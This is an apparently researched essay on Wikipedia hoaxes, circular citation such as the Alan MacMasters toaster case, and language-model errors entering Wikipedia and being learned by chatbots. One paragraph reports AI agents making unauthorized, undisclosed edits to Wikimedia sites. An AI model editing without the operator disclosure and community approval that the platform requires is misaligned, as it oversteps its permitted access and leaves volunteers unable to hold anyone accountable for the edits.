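Only an author who knows that a claim is false can confess to making it up. Someone who pasted in a chatbot's mistake in good faith might answer an email like the one to Eaton by insisting that the information was correct. If the person mentioned the chatbot, an editor would at least know which other edits to check, though not which sentences in them were wrong.

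Looking through unsourced pages would also catch fewer AI-written hoaxes, because language models readily supply references. An editor noticed the Isaacson biography because it had no references, and with three invented ones it wouldn't have looked unsourced.

Routine maintenance can catch a falsehood whether a prankster or a language model made it up. An ISBN with a made-up last digit, for example, fails the checksum nine times out of ten. But models can also attach a working identifier to a reference with the wrong authors, as Topaz and colleagues found, and a check of the number alone would miss that error. The checksum also can't show whether a real book supports the sentence that cites it.

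Specialists can recognize honest mistakes as well as hoaxes, but Mustelodon was easier to suspect because the whole animal was unfamiliar to them. A wrong date in an article on a real fossil looks unremarkable, and to catch it a specialist would have to remember the right date or open the source.

The detection software is poorly suited to AI-generated errors. Kumar and colleagues' program rates whole articles, so it would probably miss a false sentence in a genuine one. Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke found that language models predicted the words of hoaxes less accurately than those of genuine articles, perhaps partly because the genuine ones were in the models' training data. A model tends to produce words that it calculates to be likely, so its own falsehoods could look more genuine on this measure than a human hoaxer's.

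The checks on Legolas2186's articles are the best precedent for finding false sentences that have plausible footnotes. Volunteers had to compare his quotations and claims with the sources he cited, and did so only after they began to distrust him.

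## How false entries spread to other sources and came back as evidence

Checking cited sources, as volunteers did for Legolas2186's articles, fails to expose a false claim when the source also contains it. This can happen if the source's author took the claim from Wikipedia.

### How a false claim gets a real source

Circular citation usually happens in four steps:

1. Someone adds a false claim to Wikipedia without a source.
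2. A journalist or author repeats it in print, usually without mentioning Wikipedia.
3. An editor, often in good faith, cites that article or book in support of the claim.
4. The next editor who checks the footnote finds a published source that supports the claim, and leaves it alone.

The webcomic *xkcd* named this "citogenesis" in 2011. After the fourth step, the false sentence looks like any other well-cited sentence. Input's *A long-running Wikipedia hoax and the problem of circular reporting* says citogenesis is so hard to detect that its prevalence is practically impossible to know.

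A published copy can also bring a claim back after editors have removed it. In 2007 someone wrote in Wikipedia's article on rabbits that people in parts of northern Canada call a group of them a "fluffle". An editor removed this in 2010. It returned in 2015 with a 2011 source, whose author had presumably picked up the word, directly or indirectly, from Wikipedia before the removal. In 2023 the linguist Ben Zimmer traced the word to the 2007 edit.

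Several reports of a claim are strong evidence only if the reporters checked it independently. Suppose a reporter who checks facts is ten times as likely to print a true claim as a false one. If three such reporters check a claim independently and all print it, the odds that it is true rise by a factor of 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000. A reporter who copies Wikipedia would print the claim whether or not it was true, so even thirty copied reports leave the odds unchanged. A reader with three newspaper articles usually can't tell whether the reporters checked the claim or copied it. Why Evolution Is True's *Wikipedia is an error multiplier* (2014) adds that whole websites copy Wikipedia and so seem to confirm its errors independently.

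### Looking for a source older than the first edit

According to The Signpost, the most obvious way to find out whether a claim began on Wikipedia is to check whether it existed before it appeared there. An editor uses the page history to find the very first edit that included the claim, then searches for older sources that support it. The source for "fluffle", for example, was four years older than the 2015 edit that included the word, but four years younger than the one from 2007.

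An editor used this test on the discussion page for Wikipedia's list of citogenesis incidents after someone added an entry about the actor Roger Moore. The editor doubted that the case belonged there and found eight sources that mentioned the claim, most of them connected with Durham University or its student press. But none of the dated sources was older than the suspect edit, so the editor left the entry on the list.

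The test can be wrong in both directions. A true fact may fail it if the only earlier source is a book that nobody has digitized or one of the many web pages with no date. A claim that passes didn't start on Wikipedia, but it may still be false. Every invented botanist in Appletons' *Cyclopædia* would pass, because that work was published more than a century before Wikipedia began.

Another approach is to follow each source back to where its author got the claim. The Why Evolution Is True post describes how its author and an experienced Wikipedia editor did this for a doubtful term. Every use they found outside Wikipedia led back to Wikipedia, and the Wikipedia article on the term was deleted. Tracing sources this way is more convincing than comparing dates, but it takes much longer and depends on authors leaving some trace of what they read.

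A clear answer from a primary source may not be enough to correct a Wikipedia page. In 2009 an editor gave the wrong release year, 1991, for the Casio F-91W digital watch, and a BBC article repeated it in 2011. People who contacted primary sources were repeatedly told that the year was 1989, but Wikipedia normally treats the BBC as reliable, and a private reply isn't a published source. Editors restored the correct year only after KSNV, a television station, gave them a source to cite by reporting on the mistake in 2019.

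### The man who didn't invent the toaster

The best-documented case of circular citation began on 6 February 2012, in a lecture to engineering students at the University of Surrey. The lecturer warned the class not to use Wikipedia as a source and mentioned a friend who had named himself there as the inventor of the toaster. According to the BBC's *Alan MacMasters*, a student called Alex then replaced the friend's name with that of Alan MacMasters, who was sitting beside him, and added that MacMasters had invented the toaster in Edinburgh in 1893. None of the students knew who had really invented it.

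The Daily Mirror soon included MacMasters's toaster in a list of life-changing British inventions. In February 2013 Alex wrote a whole Wikipedia article about MacMasters, partly to see how long it would take editors to catch him. He illustrated it with a photograph of himself, altered to look Victorian.

The article began as a couple of sentences. Over the years Alex added increasingly ridiculous details, including work on the lighting of the London Underground. News outlets and others repeated some of these, and he cited their reports in the article. "I would cite them, and they would become fact," he told the BBC. He told the blog of Wikipediocracy, a forum for critics of Wikipedia, that other editors had added many of the later embellishments.

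Some of the invented details fitted the real history of toasters well. Hagley's *The History of Making Toast* (2017) explains that the main technical problem for early electric toasters was finding a heating element that could survive repeated high temperatures, and that Albert Marsh created a suitable alloy, Nichrome, in 1905. An electric toaster from 1893 should therefore have worked badly. The Wikipedia article described MacMasters's toaster as a commercial failure and included an anecdote in which its heating elements melted and set fire to a woman's kitchen table. These details might have made the story more believable to a reader who knew about Nichrome.

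More than a dozen books in several languages named MacMasters as the inventor, as did Brand Scotland, a Scottish government website. A Scottish primary school held a day of activities in his memory, where children painted slices of toast, and a chef on the BBC cookery programme *Great British Menu* made a dessert in his honour. In 2018 the public nominated him for the new £50 note, and the Bank of England put him on a list of 989 eligible scientists. The Bank told the BBC that it dropped him after further checks.

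In July 2022 a teacher in Kent mentioned the Wikipedia article on MacMasters in class. Adam, a 15-year-old pupil who was studying photography, thought the portrait of MacMasters looked edited and posted his suspicion on Reddit that day. He still believed MacMasters was real. Someone shared the post on Wikipediocracy, and Wikipedia editors nominated the article for deletion within 24 hours. Within a week it had a hoax label. In September editors redirected the page to one about hoaxes. By the time Adam noticed the photograph, the false claim had lasted ten years and five months, and the separate article nine years and five months.

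Heather Ford, who studies Wikipedia at the University of Technology Sydney, described the case to the BBC as circular referencing, and the BBC suggests that this may be part of the reason the hoax lasted so long. That seems likely, but we can't tell from this case how much the sources that repeated the hoax helped it last, since Jar'Edo Wens lasted almost as long with no sources. Checking the footnotes would have supported the hoax, because the newspapers and books did credit MacMasters. Adam caught it by looking at the photograph, the only piece of evidence Alex had made himself.

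Adam may not have been the first to notice something was wrong. In the Wikipediocracy interview, Alex claimed that knowledge of the hoax had been "widespread". If so, many people knew and did nothing, as happened with the mayor of the small Chinese town.

### The "Brazilian aardvark"

In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old from New York, added a claim to Wikipedia's article on the coati that the animal was "also known as" the Brazilian aardvark. The coati is a raccoon relative from the Americas and isn't closely related to the aardvark, which lives in Africa. Breves made up the name as a private joke after he and his brother mistook coatis for aardvarks at the Iguaçu Falls in Brazil.

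About a year later he searched for the phrase and found it on hundreds of websites. On 21 June 2010 the Independent, the Daily Express, the Metro and the Daily Telegraph all used it in stories about exotic animals living wild in Britain. Three of them placed the animals in Cumbria. The four papers probably all worked from the same announcement, so together they were weaker evidence than four independent reports. An editor eventually cited a newspaper article as evidence for the name on Wikipedia, where it had started.

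The name also appeared in books from two university presses. One, published by Cambridge in 2014, uses it in a passage about the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon. He had complained that nearly every writer on the coati copied the same mistake about its toes from one earlier author.

Wikipedia removed the name in May 2014, after an article by Eric Randall in The New Yorker exposed the joke. The name had been up for almost six years, and by then it was harder to call it wrong. English has no authority that approves animal names, and a name becomes established when people use it. When a coati escaped in Buckinghamshire in February 2013, the local paper's headline was about a Brazilian aardvark on the loose. Wikipedia's sister dictionary, Wiktionary, has an entry for "Brazilian aardvark" that includes that headline among its examples of the term in use.

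Breves's edit could be read as a claim about what coatis are or about what people call them. Coatis are not a kind of aardvark, however many newspapers print that they are. But nobody called them "Brazilian aardvarks" in 2008, and by 2013 at least a few people did. Many recent uses of the name are jokes about the hoax or discussions of it, which is the strongest reason to doubt that the name is now established. One of Wiktionary's examples comes from Tom Phillips's *Truth: A Brief History of Total Bullsh\*t*, which retells the story. Wiktionary's treatment seems right to me, because it records the term as one that people have used and its references lead to Randall's article.

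Repeated use can make a false claim true only if the claim is about a word or name. It can't make Alan MacMasters the inventor of the toaster. Most of the AI-generated errors described so far are also about facts that repetition can't change, such as a date of birth or who wrote a paper. But a technical term that a language model invents could become established, as "Brazilian aardvark" did, if enough people find it useful.

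### A test of journalists: the Maurice Jarre quotation

The aardvark joke had years to spread, but in 2009 Shane Fitzgerald, a 22-year-old student at University College Dublin, showed that a day could be enough. He wanted to find out whether journalists used Wikipedia as a primary source. When the French composer Maurice Jarre died on 28 March, Fitzgerald added made-up quotations to Jarre's Wikipedia article, in which the composer called his life "one long soundtrack" and imagined a last waltz playing in his head as he died.

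Wikipedia's editors did fairly well. According to the Guardian's readers' editor, quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review, they removed the unsourced text twice on 30 March, the second time after six minutes. Fitzgerald's third attempt stayed up for about 25 hours.

Newspapers were much worse at catching the fake quotations. The Guardian's obituary, published on 31 March, opened with one and closed with another. Fitzgerald later wrote that papers in England, India, the United States and Australia had used his words. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that most of them didn't know the quotations were fake until he contacted them.

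The false quotations appeared at a nearly ideal time to spread. Dozens of journalists needed to write about the same man within a day or two, and the quotations suited the first and last lines of an obituary. On an ordinary day, hardly anyone would have copied them. The case therefore can't show how often journalists copy from Wikipedia in general, but it does show that quick removal doesn't always prevent copying. Patrollers catch most hoax articles within an hour, which is too soon for anyone to reuse them on most subjects, but may be long enough when a person is suddenly in the news.

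A similar hoax had spread in February 2009, a month before Jarre's death. Someone added an extra name, Wilhelm, to the already long name of Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, a new German minister, and scores of news outlets printed it. The hoaxer later said they had wondered whether anyone would notice one more name.

### A panda subspecies in ten other languages

Wikipedia's language editions, like newspapers, can repeat a false entry and then be cited as evidence for it. In July 2023 an anonymous reader pointed out that one of the three subspecies listed in the English article on the giant panda, *Ailuropoda melanoleuca hastorni*, didn't seem to exist anywhere else. Wikipedia's *Talk:Giant panda* records how editors traced its origin.

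The editor who had added the subspecies to the article more than five years earlier answered within an hour, "I probably just copied it from Spanish Wikipedia." The Spanish article on the panda listed the subspecies in the box of basic facts beside the text. Spanish editors had already deleted a separate page about the subspecies three times as vandalism, but they had missed the false statement in the panda article.

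English Wikipedia had made much the same mistake. In 2017 an editor removed the subspecies from the article on the panda's genus because every source seemed to trace back to Wikipedia. The article on the panda itself either kept the claim or gained it soon afterwards, and nobody noticed that the two articles disagreed. The Chinese edition used a name that translates as "Yunnan giant panda". An editor called Carter looked into that name and found mentions of pandas in Yunnan only in connection with a 2015 poaching case, and nothing to suggest a separate subspecies.

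Carter removed the claim from the English article about an hour and a half after the reader's complaint. Two days later, Carter checked the panda articles in every language listed beside the English one and removed *hastorni* from nine of them. The Chinese article also contained the name, but it was locked. Carter warned that the name might remain in a few more articles where editors had written it in another script or hidden the list in a collapsed box. Carter could only hope that local editors would understand the explanation in English and not restore the subspecies.

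Nobody in the discussion identified who invented the subspecies or proved that it was a deliberate hoax, though one editor thought this likely. The editor who brought it into English did not intend to deceive anyone. Copies like this one are hard to avoid because translating articles between editions is a normal and useful way to write Wikipedia. Each copy also gives a claim another independent chance to survive, as happened with the translated articles on Mustelodon.

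### What happens to the copies

After editors remove a false claim from Wikipedia, it persists in copies and in the minds of people who believed it. The table compares how long claims last on Wikipedia and in the copies.

| Claim | Time on English Wikipedia | Copies after exposure |
|---|---|---|
| MacMasters invented the toaster | Over 10 years | Gone from Brand Scotland; still on at least two other websites |
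| "Brazilian aardvark" | Almost 6 years | Still in printed books |
| Panda subspecies *hastorni* | Over 5 years | Removed from nine other language editions; a tenth was locked |
| Jarre quotations | About 25 hours at the longest | The Guardian printed a correction; most papers needed to be told |

Copies that update automatically from Wikipedia, such as Google's excerpts, can disappear soon after the original, but copies that a person has rewritten stay until somebody changes them by hand. Brand Scotland still credited MacMasters in mid-October 2022, about three months after Adam's post, and had stopped by the time the BBC published its account that November. ACM Ubiquity's *toaster extraordinary ordinary things*, a history of the toaster on an Association for Computing Machinery blog, still credits "Scotsman Alan MacMasters" with the invention. Home Grail's *Who Invented the Toaster?*, on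 a site that earns commission from shopping links, also credits him and attaches a footnote to his name. It adds that the machine was called the Eclipse and that the Crompton Company makes it. A search for Wikipedia's old wording wouldn't find a reworded page like this.

In these examples, a copy was usually corrected because a particular person looked for it or contacted its publisher. Fitzgerald wrote to newspapers, and Carter opened the panda articles one by one. According to The Signpost, when editors deleted Mustelodon, volunteers from the palaeontology group also removed every trace of it from genuine articles. The volunteers could do this only within Wikipedia. They can't correct the cat book that mentions the animal, or the several published books that, according to Input, discussed Jar'Edo Wens before anyone exposed the hoax.

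Deleting a false entry can even make its copies harder to refute. According to the Why Evolution Is True post, administrators deleted the article on the doubtful term along with the page that held most of the discussion discrediting it. Anyone who later saw the term on another website would not have found the reasons for rejecting it. Wikipedia's redirect from MacMasters's name to a page about hoaxes is a better solution, because anyone who looks him up there learns that he was invented.

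Nobody seems to have measured how often copies are corrected after Wikipedia removes the original. The examples above can't supply a rate, because people remember the copies that embarrassed a newspaper or a government and forget the rest. A study would need to list the copies of many hoaxes on the day of deletion and check them again a year or more later. The closest figure is Shi and colleagues' median of 3.68 years for citations of retracted papers, where Wikipedia holds the copy that needs correcting. Wikipedia's editors had a public retraction notice and sometimes a bot to alert them. A blogger who copied the toaster story had neither, so I expect most copies of Wikipedia hoaxes to last longer than 3.68 years, and many to last as long as the website or book they are in.

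No one has measured belief in the hoaxes either. Several people who replied to Adam's post had used the fake portrait in school presentations, but they at least learned that it was fake. The children who painted toast for MacMasters may never have learned that he was a hoax, unless their school told them.

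## AI-written errors inside Wikipedia

Wikipedia's page histories show which account saved an edit and when, but usually not whether a language model wrote it. Researchers usually have to estimate how much AI text reaches the site by using an AI detector, software that estimates from the wording whether a language model wrote a passage. Measuring how much of that text is false takes longer, because somebody has to read the sources.

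### How much AI text arrives

*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) gives an early estimate of how many new articles are AI-generated, using two detectors, the commercial GPTZero and the open-source Binoculars. The detectors flagged more than 5% of new articles on English Wikipedia as AI-generated, and smaller shares in German, French and Italian. The English sample was about 3,000 articles created in August 2024, according to the Wikipedia article *Artificial intelligence in Wikimedia projects*. The flagged articles were typically lower in quality, and many promoted their subject or took sides in a controversy.

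The share seems to have been much higher by late 2025. Ellia Lebleu, a doctoral student who co-founded the volunteer group WikiProject AI Cleanup, worked with the detection company Pangram to measure it. Pangram's software flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15–16% in early 2026. Lebleu gave these figures to IEEE Spectrum in October 2026, according to Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026). AI agents wrote that summary of the interview and no person read it before publication, so it may contain errors.

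The 20% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 5%, because it comes from a different detector and includes drafts, many of which never become articles. The reason for the fall in early 2026 is unknown. New rules against AI text may have worked, or people may have switched to newer models that Pangram's software hadn't learned to recognize. If language models wrote a constant 21% of new pages, and the detector caught 95% of those pages in late 2025 but 74% a few months later, it would report about 20% and then about 15.5%.

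Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* covers people who learned to edit through the organization's programmes, many of them university students. These programmes bring in about 19% of new active editors on English Wikipedia. Staff ran Pangram's detector on the 3,078 articles that participants had created since 2022, and it flagged 178 (5.8%). None of the flagged articles predated ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the flagged share rose from term to term. From that trend, Wiki Education expected about 25% of participants to add AI text to live articles in autumn 2025, but 5% did so after the organization introduced training and automatic warnings.

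Some AI use on Korean Wikipedia can be counted without a detector. In spring 2025 the edition introduced WikiVault, a tool that uses a language model mainly to translate English articles, and the software tags every edit made with it. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) found that only 55 editors used the tool in its first ten months. They created 7,607 articles with it, 11.1% of all new ones, and their WikiVault edits supplied 27% of all text added to the edition. Total AI use must have been higher, since the tag doesn't cover text pasted in from a chatbot.

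| Source | What it counted | Period | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks and colleagues | New English articles | August 2024 | Over 5% |
| Wiki Education | New articles from its programmes | 2022 to mid-2025 | 5.8% |
| Lebleu and Pangram | New articles and drafts | Late 2025 | About 20% |
| Lebleu and Pangram | New articles and drafts | Early 2026 | 15–16% |
| Song and colleagues | New Korean articles made with WikiVault | May 2025 to February 2026 | 11.1% |

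Most of these figures cover new pages. They leave out AI-written sentences in older articles.

### What a detector can miss

Like the hoax-finding software, a detector scores each text and flags those that reach a chosen threshold. A lower threshold flags more AI text but also more human writing.

Brooks and colleagues set the detectors' thresholds so that they wrongly flagged 1% of articles from before the release of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. People had almost certainly written those articles, so any flag on them was a mistake.

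This method fixes the rate of false alarms but leaves the rate of misses unknown. The share of articles that a detector flags is

flagged share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

where p is the true share of AI-written articles, s is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the false alarm rate. With f at 1% and a flagged share of 5%, p is about 4% if the detector catches everything. If it catches half of the AI-written articles, p is about 8%, and if it catches a quarter, p is about 17%. Brooks and colleagues therefore describe their estimates as lower bounds.

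Detectors' miss rate depends heavily on how people use the model. *TSM-Bench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) tested four ready-made detectors, including Binoculars, on English text from GPT-4o. When the model had written a whole article from a one-line request, every detector was right more than 93% of the time. When it did more realistic tasks, such as writing a paragraph from supplied sources, continuing a paragraph that a person had started, summarizing an article or making a biased sentence neutral, accuracy fell to between 47% and 73%. Guessing would have scored 50%.

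A model continuing someone else's paragraph from supplied facts has less freedom, so its wording is closer to a person's. The detectors may also have learned the wrong cues. When Quaremba and colleagues trained a detector on whole articles generated from simple prompts, it relied heavily on superficial signs such as the symbols that mark section headings, which don't help it judge a paragraph without headings.

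Training detectors on the realistic tasks helped. Across three languages, two such detectors averaged between 80% and 92% on paragraphs and summaries, but only about 65% on single rewritten sentences. The test used models that are now old and didn't include Pangram, so it can't show how much the most recent estimates miss. But it suggests that the estimates are most reliable for whole articles and least reliable for small additions to existing ones.

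Pangram has done well in other tests. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) cites a 2025 evaluation by Jabarian and Imas, who found that it almost never made either kind of mistake, even on AI text that other software had altered to seem human. Researchers working with Wiki Education ran it on student edits from 2015 to ChatGPT's release, and it classified all of them as human. But it did raise false alarms on bibliographies and outlines, which contain little continuous prose.

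Student work from before 2022 is a good test of false alarms, but people who have read a lot of chatbot prose since then may have picked up some of its habits, and the older work can't show whether Pangram would wrongly flag their writing. The low miss rate in the 2025 evaluation also may not hold for models released later.

Researchers can also estimate AI use from word frequencies, a method that *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) mentions as an alternative to detectors. If words that chatbots overuse suddenly become common across thousands of articles, AI use has probably risen, but the count doesn't identify which articles are responsible. Wikipedia's volunteers began with a similar idea. In 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*, Lebleu recalls that a few AI catchphrases, such as "stands as a testament", led them to the most obvious cases. By 2025 such phrases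 had become less useful, and volunteers were looking for patterns of sentence structure, which aren't proof of AI use on their own.

### Real sources that don't support the text

A detector can't determine whether a passage is true, so about half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month in the summer of 2025 checking the 178 flagged articles by hand. Only 7% of the articles, or about 12, cited invented sources, though the staff had expected to find many. More than two-thirds cited real, relevant sources that didn't support the claims attributed to them. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence was unsupported by its source.

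The low share of invented sources is compatible with the finding by Topaz and colleagues that models often made up biomedical references, because those models had to answer without searching the web. Lebleu attributes the decline in invented references to retrieval, in which a chatbot searches for current pages as it answers. A chatbot that searches can usually find a real publication on the subject, but it often gets the contents wrong. According to Le Fil IA, Lebleu says citations that don't support their claims are extremely common.

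At a panel discussion in September 2026, Wiki Education's chief technology officer, Sage Ross, said that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that tying a particular claim to a particular source is where AI "usually completely breaks down". Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) also quotes Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College. In his students' flagged text, Wunsch has always found some claim that its source doesn't support. He has also noticed that chatbots tend to use free web pages rather than authoritative books and scholarship behind a paywall.

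WikiProject AI Cleanup uses the Wikipedia article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* as an example, and *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) describes the case for readers in Taiwan. The Wikipedia article had AI-written paragraphs that cited German and French sources. Both sources existed but were off topic, and the French one was about a different species. To catch the error, someone had to open both and know enough German and French to see that they didn't match the text.

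A claim that fails verification may still be true and appear in another publication. Wiki Education points out that an editor can't tell from the cited source whether the claim is true. The review therefore measured how much of the text its citations didn't support, and the share that was false could be much lower.

It also lacks a comparison with human writing. Wiki Education doesn't report the same check for the 2,900 articles that the detector passed, and students who write their own text presumably attach some claims to the wrong source too. Ordinary carelessness is unlikely to explain why nearly every cited sentence failed in most of the flagged articles, but the check doesn't show how much more often cited sentences fail in AI-written text than in human-written text.

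At least 119 of the 3,078 articles, or almost 4%, were flagged and had unsupported claims. Across Wikipedia, Pangram flagged 15–20% of new articles and drafts. If two-thirds of those also had unsupported claims, as in this sample, 10–13% of new pages would have the same problem. That is a rough guess, because Wiki Education's participants had training and supervision that most newcomers don't get, and newer models may cite sources more accurately.

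### Errors added in translation

404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that volunteers found errors introduced by translators for the Open Knowledge Association, a nonprofit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with language models. Translating an article should be safer than writing a new one, since the claims and footnotes already exist, but the translations still added errors.

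A draft about the French La Bourdonnaye family cited a page of a book for the family's origins, but Lebleu found that the page didn't mention the family. The translated article on the 1879 French Senate election had new paragraphs that cited unrelated sources. Other translations attached claims to the wrong sources or added sentences with no source.

Lebleu found several of these errors by checking the first few translations on a list, so they are less likely to be rare accidents. But 404 Media gives no overall error rate, and a handful of articles out of more than 1,500 is too small a sample to estimate one.

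The association's job advertisement offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and listed 5 to 20 articles a week as the expected output. A translator working the full 40 hours would have two to eight hours per article, which isn't long for checking dozens of footnotes in another language. Jonathan Zimmermann, the association's founder, told 404 Media that it pays by the hour, sets no fixed quota and requires translators to compare their text with the cited sources. He accepted that errors occur and said that some of the problem cases came from translators who produced unusually many articles for the time they spent. Wikipedia's editors put the association's translators under stricter rules but didn't ban their work.

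These errors may be harder to notice than those in a new article. A reader who sees many footnotes in a translation can reasonably assume that editors of the original checked them, but those checks would not cover any sentence the language model added or footnote it moved.

Accurate translation can spread errors too. One Korean editor told Song and colleagues that using WikiVault means assuming the English article's sources are reasonably sound. The editor checked references that were freely available online, but found that works requiring library access were often hard to get in Korea. An unsupported sentence in the English article could therefore pass into Korean with its footnote intact, much as the invented panda subspecies passed from Spanish into English.

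Editors also differed in how carefully they reviewed the tool's output. One compared it with the English original and a second machine translation, while another usually published the text straight away and planned to review it later. The backlog of unreviewed translations grew, and one editor put it at 3,366 articles, though that number may include work from other translation tools. In February 2026 the community limited how many times a day each person could use WikiVault. Song and colleagues didn't check the articles for accuracy, so their study doesn't measure how much of the text was wrong.

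Smaller editions have fewer people to do this work. One editor estimated that Korean Wikipedia has about 10% as many articles as the English edition but only 2.5% as many active contributors. By that estimate, each Korean contributor has about four times as many articles to look after as an English one.

Reeves and Simperl (2025) report in *Machines in the Margins* that software generated more than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions of Wikipedia. In the Egyptian Arabic edition, a single user generated more than a million articles, whose quality is disputed. These totals don't measure language-model use, because programs have written articles for Wikipedia since its early years, when one converted US census results into entries. But they show that one person with a program can add more articles than a small community could read.

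### AI-generated sources and automated edits

Even a careful human writer can add an AI-generated falsehood to an article by taking it from a published source. The French news outlet Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. More than 30,000 references and footnotes on Wikipedia lead to 2,187 of these sites, according to LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026).

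As with circular citation, an editor who opens one of these sources may well find the claim there. The editor would have to recognize that the site is unreliable in order to object. The count doesn't measure how many of the claims are false, because an AI-generated news site can also repeat accurate reports.

Editors are increasingly likely to come across such pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) sampled more than 5 million web pages from 2019 to 2026 and estimated how many contained AI-generated text, correcting for the detectors' false alarms and misses. The share rose from almost zero before 2022 to nearly 25% by August 2026. It was highest among pages on the fringes of the web's link network, and lower on government and university sites than on commercial ones. Someone writing about an obscure subject may have little except fringe pages to cite.

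Software can now edit Wikipedia without a person choosing each change. On 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, reported unauthorized edits that it believes came from AI agents operated by OpenAI. Almost all were tests in "sandbox" areas, which general readers don't see, and the foundation found no evidence that its systems or data had been compromised (Gil, 2026, *Wikimedia Detected Activity From OpenAI’s ‘Rogue’ Agents Across Its Platforms*). Wikimedia allows automated editing only if the operator discloses it and the community approves. The incident added almost no false text to articles, but if an undisclosed agent did add false claims, volunteers would have no author to question.

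### How long the errors stay

Even the oldest errors from ChatGPT are only about four years old, but Wiki Education's review indirectly suggests that some last well beyond the first days. Flagged articles began to appear in the terms after ChatGPT's release, but staff didn't review them systematically until the summer of 2025, so the oldest may have been up for about two years. Most were probably newer, since the share of flagged articles kept rising. Wiki Education doesn't give the articles' ages or the number that other editors had already corrected, so its review can't be used to calculate a survival rate.

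These articles had more supervision than most. Wiki Education's staff had been spot-checking new editors' work since ChatGPT's release, but mainly to see whether the cited sources existed. The typical error cites a real source, so that check would not catch it. Staff found the extent of the problem only after the detector flagged a list of articles and they compared the text with its sources.

Some AI text also stayed in other articles long enough for students to copy it. In a handful of cases, the detector flagged a student's practice page because the student had pasted in an AI-written section of an existing Wikipedia article to work on. If the student had then improved the wording but left the facts alone, any errors would have remained in a section that now seemed to have been carefully edited.

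Finding an error didn't always lead to its removal. Wiki Education's staff proposed deleting several articles whose content they considered entirely made up, but other editors removed the notices. The same procedure had failed to remove Mustelodon in 2008.

The Korean study comes closest to tracking what happens to AI-assisted text over time. Song and colleagues compared 4,360 articles created with WikiVault to the same number of other new articles, matched by creation week, broad topic and whether an English version existed. For each week, they recorded whether anyone removed text from each article.

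| Time since creation | Extra chance that someone removed text from a WikiVault article |
|---|---|
| Week of creation | 13.6 percentage points |
| Following week | 2.0 points |
| Each of the next 11 weeks | Between 0 and 0.6 points |

The pattern was similar when editors used the tool to change an existing article. In the following week, editors were 5.4 percentage points more likely to remove text from it than from a similar article without WikiVault edits. By the fourth week the researchers could no longer detect a difference.

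This resembles the hoax data, in which most detection happens early, but it doesn't measure how long errors last. People may have been removing clumsy phrases or broken links, and the translators may have made many of the cuts. WikiVault articles were also longer, so there was more to trim. The results do suggest that any extra scrutiny of these articles mostly ended within two weeks, while thousands of translations were still waiting for review.

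None of these studies records when particular AI-written false statements or hoax articles appeared and when they were removed. Without those dates, how long AI-written errors last can't be compared directly with how long the 21,218 hoaxes that Kumar and colleagues studied lasted.

Wikipedia's page histories contain much of the missing information. Researchers could draw a random sample of AI-written passages, check every claim against its source, and trace each unsupported or false claim to the edit that removed it. They would also have to count the unsupported or false claims that are still up, since leaving out undetected hoaxes is the main weakness of the hoax data. To find out whether AI-written errors last longer, they would need to compare them with errors in human-written passages of the same age on similar subjects. Korean Wikipedia would be a good place to start, because its tags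 identify thousands of AI-assisted edits without a detector.

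## How chatbots absorb and repeat false content

A Wikipedia editor can remove a false sentence in seconds, but chatbots may keep repeating the claim. How long they repeat it depends largely on how it reached them.

### Training and retrieval

A chatbot can pick up a claim through training. Developers collect a huge amount of text up to a cut-off date and adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts that text well. The finished model has no link back to the pages it was trained on, so it doesn't change if editors later delete one. The claim remains until the developers release a new model that hasn't learned it and people stop using the old one. Anyone can download an open-weight model and keep running it, so some copies may never go out of use, just as there are still copies of the 1934 dictionary that define "dord".

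The other route is retrieval. The chatbot turns the user's question into a search, the search engine returns pages or extracts, and the model writes an answer with that text added to its input. A false claim that arrives this way can disappear from answers soon after someone corrects the page, once the search engine updates its stored copy. It can also outlast the correction if the search returns another page that copied the claim.

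Many chatbots use both routes, and users often can't tell which one produced an answer. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured how much search contributes. Over two weeks in February 2026, they asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about each day's BBC News stories, which were too recent to be in any model's training data. In a separate test with search switched off, accuracy was 51–61%, compared with 89–97% with search. Guessing among the five options would have scored 20%, so the models could work out some answers without searching.

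### A meaningless phrase that several models learned

"Vegetative electron microscopy" sounds like a laboratory technique but means nothing. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace it to two unrelated accidents. In the 1950s, the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* published two papers set in columns. Decades later, digitization joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The phrase then appeared in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers, in 2017 and 2019, probably through a translation error. Scanning electron microscopy is a real technique, and the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

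To find out which models had learned the phrase, the researchers gave them snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT didn't. The phrase persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both from 2024. Based on what developers have disclosed about their training data, Snoswell and colleagues think the models most likely learned it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

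This test makes it easy for a model to reproduce the phrase because the snippet supplies the surrounding words. It shows that the models had absorbed the phrase, but not how often a chatbot would use it to answer an ordinary question.

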